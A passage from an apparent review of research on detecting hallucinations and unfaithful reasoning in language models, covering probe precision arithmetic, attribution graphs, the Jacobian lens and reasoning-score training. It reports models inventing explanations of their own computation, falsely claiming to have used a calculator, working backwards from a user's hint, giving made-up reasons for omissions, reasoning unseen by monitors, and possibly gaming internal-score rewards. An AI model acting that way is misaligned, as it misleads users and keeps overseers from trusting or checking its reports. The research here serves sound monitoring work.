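| 14B probe averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | At least 198 ms |

A probe on the chatbot itself can take even less computation, because the model computes the activations anyway as it writes. Sampling takes far more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT's ten extra answers take about ten minutes of processor time per question with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the method's AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.56. SAPLMA scored 0.75 there and took about a tenth of a second once the activations were available. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.68 and took one extra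 run. This may be the best option for a company that can't see the activations and has no labeled examples.

### How many warnings are right

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are hallucinations, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 45 of the 50 hallucinations and 95 of the 950 correct answers, so only about 32% of the answers it flags are hallucinations.

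In general, if h is the share of answers that are hallucinations, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of correct answers that it flags, then

precision = c × h ÷ (c × h + f × (1 − h))

| Share of answers that are hallucinations | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 35% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% |

Researchers often test detectors on sets where half the answers are false, and in the RAGTruth test about 35% are. A good chatbot gives fewer false answers, so its users would find much lower precision than the researchers report. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a detector that catches all 50 can flag only about 5 of the 950 correct answers if 90% of its warnings are to be right.

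The example also assumes a better detector than current ones. If the scores of true and false answers each follow a bell curve of the same width, catching 90% of false answers while flagging 10% of true ones requires an AUROC of about 0.96. A detector with Rathmayr and colleagues' AUROC of 0.894 would catch about 81% of false answers while flagging 19% of true ones. At a 5% hallucination rate, about 18% of its warnings would be correct.

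Measured results show the same effect. Two of the six RAGTruth chatbots, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, hallucinated in about 10% of their responses. On those two, the best probe's F1 at the standard threshold was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 on all six. In Dassen and colleagues' tests, about 19% of the 8B model's citations were false, and only a third of their best detector's warnings were right.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. In the example with 1,000 answers, 860 get no warning and only 5 of those are false, an error rate of 0.6% compared with 5% for all the answers. The harm from false alarms depends on what the chatbot does after a warning. If it searches the web, it makes 95 unnecessary searches. If it withholds the answer, it withholds 95 correct answers along with 45 false ones.

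## Whether internal signals can tell real reasoning from invented reasoning

Most hallucination detectors look for false facts or claims that a document doesn't support. A worked solution raises a different problem, because an answer key can't show whether the model used the steps it wrote.

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 6 + 5, and it writes that 17 × 6 is 102 and the answer is 107. A researcher might want to know whether the network computed 102, whether the answer depended on that number, and whether the step is valid. The network might have computed 102 but taken 107 from a memorized worked example. If it had instead computed 112, added 5 and answered 117, its reasoning would have been real but wrong.

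### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues found that the first route gives a sum near 92. The last digit is 5, and the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by different processes. Training strengthened whatever circuits produced correct sums, while the explanations imitate those in the training text.

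A detector should not flag the answer 95, because the model really computed it. The last-digit feature also helps with addition when the text contains no explicit sum. In a list of references, it was active where the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Memorizing "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the model uses this feature to date a journal.

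### A cosine the model could not compute

A false explanation matters more when the model didn't calculate the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems. One needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude 3.5 Haiku can find. The other two needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute, at least not directly.

In one of the cosine problems, the model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. In the other, the user said they had got a final answer of 4 by hand. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The real value is about 0.76 if 23,423 is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees.

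| Problem | What the graph showed | Effect of changing the user's hint |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A path from 64 to its square root, 8 | The model still reached the right answer |
| Cosine, no hint | No sign of a calculation | |
| Cosine, with the hint "4" | A path from the 4 and the 5 to 0.8 | The written steps led to the new hint |

The researchers also suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" in the hinted problem, and the model's response moved away from 0.8. This is good evidence that the backward route produced the number.

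Changing the hint would have exposed the problem without access to the model's activations, but someone would have had to suspect the hint first. A graph can reveal an influence that nobody had thought to test, and in this case it also showed how the model turned 4 into 0.8.

The evidence that the model guessed in the calculator case is weaker, because it rests on the absence of a computational path. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model might have been doing some computation that their method can't detect, such as favouring numbers near 1 or −1, where cosines are most common. They also chose these problems with a clear idea of what they would find. And since the method takes attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain why the model used the hint. They suggest looking for internal signs of invented reasoning that hold across many prompts, which an automatic classifier could use.

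### Inserting reasoning into a model

Editing a model's written reasoning is another way to test whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using three open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models 50 requests for lists that each had one nearly certain item. For the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that item was Albert Einstein. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, telling it to leave the nearly certain item out.

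Some of the sentences gave a hostile reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Others gave a mild one, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The researchers generated 100 answers per request in each condition, then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
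| Lists with the item, hostile reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item, mild reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Model admitted the hostile reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Model admitted the mild reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The written reasoning clearly affects the answer. But following an instruction to omit a name is much simpler than carrying a number through ten steps of algebra, and Hao and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to multi-step reasoning.

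The models' later explanations were much less reliable. They typically made up a reason, such as wanting a list with more varied fields, instead of mentioning the inserted one. Safety training may partly explain this, since it discourages models from repeating hateful statements. That would help explain why Qwen3-235B admitted the mild reason four times as often as the hostile one.

The rates for DeepSeek-R1 are also probably too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question about all 30,000 answers with an inserted reason, which would include lists that still contained the item, where the model had nothing to admit. After a mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its lists, so it may have admitted the reason for about 63% of those. The same correction raises the rate for hostile reasons only from 5% to 7%.

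The researchers then looked for internal signs of these false explanations in Qwen3-8B by comparing its activations with directions for three traits. The highest correlations were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for "evil" and 0.41 for "dishonest". These correlations can't yet be used to detect lies. The 0.56 is the highest value among the 50 items rather than an average, and the researchers report no comparable figure for honest explanations. The activations might match the sycophancy direction just as closely when the model is being polite and truthful.

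### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Nobody can edit or check reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and models now do more of this unwritten reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reported that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. According to a news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems without writing out the steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

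OpenAI's research suggests that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. They call their measures imperfect.

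Writing out the steps still helps models a lot on the hardest problems, because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another before it produces a token. Each written token gives it another pass through those layers. But as *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, larger models can fit more steps into a single pass, so the steps a monitor most needs to read might be missing from the text.

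### Turning activations into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. It builds on a simpler method called the logit lens. This method takes the residual stream h from an earlier layer and turns it into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer:

logit lens = softmax(W norm(h))

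Here W holds the output list for each token, and norm rescales the stream. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the result shows which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The method works fairly well in late layers but poorly in early ones, where the network may represent a concept in a different direction from the one it uses for output.

The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating how a small change at one layer affects the end of the network:

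Jₗ = average of ∂h(last layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer l, token t)

Jacobian lens = softmax(W norm(Jₗh))

The fraction is a table, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of each number in the stream at layer l on each number in the last layer. The average covers the same token and all later ones, across 1,000 passages. Including later tokens lets the lens find words the model might use further on. Averaging over many passages removes effects specific to a single passage.

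Suppose a stream has only two numbers, and in the last layer the first is the output score for "spider" and the second is the output score for "banana". At a middle layer the stream is (1, 3), so the logit lens ranks "banana" higher. But if later layers usually swap the two numbers, Jₗ swaps them too, giving (3, 1), and the Jacobian lens correctly ranks "spider" higher.

In the real version of this example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", it showed Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 in later and later layers. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" partway through the word "crookedly".

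Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the thoughts people can consciously describe and use. The lens is useful for studying reasoning whether or not that comparison is correct.

### Swapping one hidden step for another

To test whether the model's answers depend on the concepts in the lens, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two concepts in the residual stream. Each concept has its own direction. They measured how much of each direction the stream contained, then exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. For example, a stream with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". When they swapped these two concepts, the model answered 6, the number of legs an ant has, instead of 8.

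They repeated the test on 50 questions that each required one unstated step. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is the same kind of evidence as replacing "Texas" with "California" in the Dallas prompt, but from more questions and newer models.

One objection is that the "spider" direction might already contain some "8", so the swap could change the answer directly. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same layers as swapping "8" for "6". But swaps of the intermediate step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. The outside reviewer, whom Anthropic had invited, found this persuasive. However, when the reviewer replicated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts, so the objection may hold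 for some questions.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the lens was missing the part of the activations that mattered. They built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from reappearing in the lens at later layers.

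Another experiment shows why the swaps are necessary, because a concept can appear in the lens even when the model's answer doesn't depend on it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage after the same swap.

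The researchers then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version of this test, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, while simpler tasks such as judging sentiment were nearly unaffected. Accuracy on math word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that the model often uses its written steps, because it can read a number from the text instead of holding it in its activations.

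### Where the lens fails

The Jacobian lens can only find concepts that match a single vocabulary token. If a model's tokenizer splits "22" into two digits, the lens may miss that number even when the model is using it. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of the network. One experiment tested whether the same swap works across many questions, such as those about France's capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them. Either would be a problem for using the lens to check arithmetic.

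The lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model. The right answer often ranked in the thousands. The number of passages probably isn't the cause, since increasing it from 30 to 150 made little difference and the replication on Qwen succeeded with 25. GPT-2 may do too little reasoning of this kind for the lens to find.

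The reviewer considers the lens good for suggesting what a model might be doing but less useful for confirming it, and expects false positives. The lens shows intermediate results but not how the network computes them. In the arithmetic example, it shows 21 and 42 but not whether the model got 21 by adding 4 and 17 the same way it adds 36 and 59.

A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect unwritten reasoning in a model that followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a baseline that only counted words in the transcript, a difference smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to find, it scored 0.59. The commenter calls that chance, although the confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.66 lies slightly above 0.5. The result is modest and comes from one informal test of a 7-billion-parameter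 model, but it is the most direct evidence here on whether the lens can detect unwritten reasoning.

Anthropic's October 2026 extension, the J++ lens, is designed to reduce the noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some tokens give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. They therefore sort activations into groups, calculate a Jacobian for each group, and combine these with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. They also filter out words that appear for no good reason. They describe the gain in reliability as preliminary.

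### Scoring the depth of each step

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, look for errors in long solutions where each step follows smoothly from the last but the conclusion is false. They convert the activations in several late layers into vocabulary scores, as the logit lens does, and measure how much those scores differ across layers. They use this measure, the Reasoning Score, to separate deep reasoning from shallow pattern matching.

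For example, if a late layer already gives "42" a probability of 0.9 and the last layer does the same, the layers between them changed nothing and the score is close to zero. If the late layer gives the highest probability to "40" and the last layer gives it to "42", the score is higher.

On the ReTruthQA dataset, Sun and colleagues found that in faulty solutions, the depth of reasoning fluctuated in the early steps and the model later went back to an earlier step that was wrong. They report that their detector, which uses these patterns, outperformed existing detectors in several subject areas.

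This supports using the score as a warning, but it's weaker evidence that the score measures reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found that the last few layers of Claude switch from intermediate concepts to the next word. If other models do the same, late layers could disagree even when the next word is a routine "therefore". A useful check would compare steps that a model has to compute with steps of the same form that it can copy from the prompt.

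Sun and colleagues also used the score in training. They started from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average for the same question. Their version, GRPO-R, adds a reward for deep reasoning at each step, using a method called potential-based shaping. Its standard form is

added reward = γΦ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

where Φ rates the reasoning so far and γ is a number close to or equal to 1. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.5. The added rewards are 0.4 and −0.1, for a total of 0.3, which is just the difference between the last rating and the first. A model therefore can't collect extra reward by padding its solution with steps.

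Sun and colleagues report better reasoning and fewer hallucinations after this training. But a model rewarded for a high internal score, like one rewarded for satisfying a probe, could learn to raise the score without making its reasoning steps more accurate.

### Following facts in a table or graph

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, studied a simpler task, in which the prompt already contains the facts the model needs. They gave Llama 2 7B 5,000 questions about films, along with lists of facts such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001", and calculated two internal measures for each answer:

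shortcut reliance = average of (attention to the direct path − attention to the rest)

alignment = average over the answer's tokens of the highest cosine similarity to any relevant fact

The direct path is the shortest chain of facts from the question's subject to the correct answer. Alignment compares the model's activations for its answer with its activations for that path and related facts.

False answers had slightly higher shortcut reliance and slightly lower alignment. With 5,000 questions, even differences this small are statistically significant. The correlations with whether an answer was correct were −0.05 for shortcut reliance and 0.15 for alignment, so the measures account for about 0.3% and 2% of the variation in correctness.

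Only 5.0% of answers were false when alignment was high and attention was spread widely. When alignment was low, 10.9% were false if attention was concentrated on the direct path and 22.2% if it was not. So among poorly aligned answers, concentrating attention on the direct path went with fewer errors, the opposite of what Li and colleagues had predicted. Doing so may often be right, since the direct path contains the answer.

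Li and colleagues report similar patterns for tables and for questions that need several facts. They also say that a detector built on the two measures beat methods based on confidence or consistency. But in the main analysis, the researchers need the correct answer to identify the direct path, and a chatbot's developer wouldn't have that answer. The film questions also need only one fact each, so they test whether a model uses the data it was given more than whether it can reason.

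### Whether a step is valid

Internal evidence can show that a network computed a step, and interventions can show that its answer depended on that step. Judging whether the step is valid still requires arithmetic, logic or knowledge of the subject.

Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system, the other diagnosis it had represented.

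The model evidently represented a diagnosis and used it. The graph also showed that pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, but a doctor would have to judge whether that weighting is sound. In another case, the model suggested asking a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath about chest pain. The question is good because it helps distinguish two heart conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared them.

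Invented reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. If the user's hint about the cosine problem had been right, working backwards from it would have produced the correct value for the cosine. The graph would have looked the same, and it would still have shown that the model had no basis for that value apart from the hint.

People can often check whether a written solution is valid without looking inside the model, by redoing the arithmetic or running the code. Unwritten steps are harder to check because someone has to find them first. Once the Jacobian lens has revealed the intermediate results 21, 42 and 49, people can check them with simple arithmetic.
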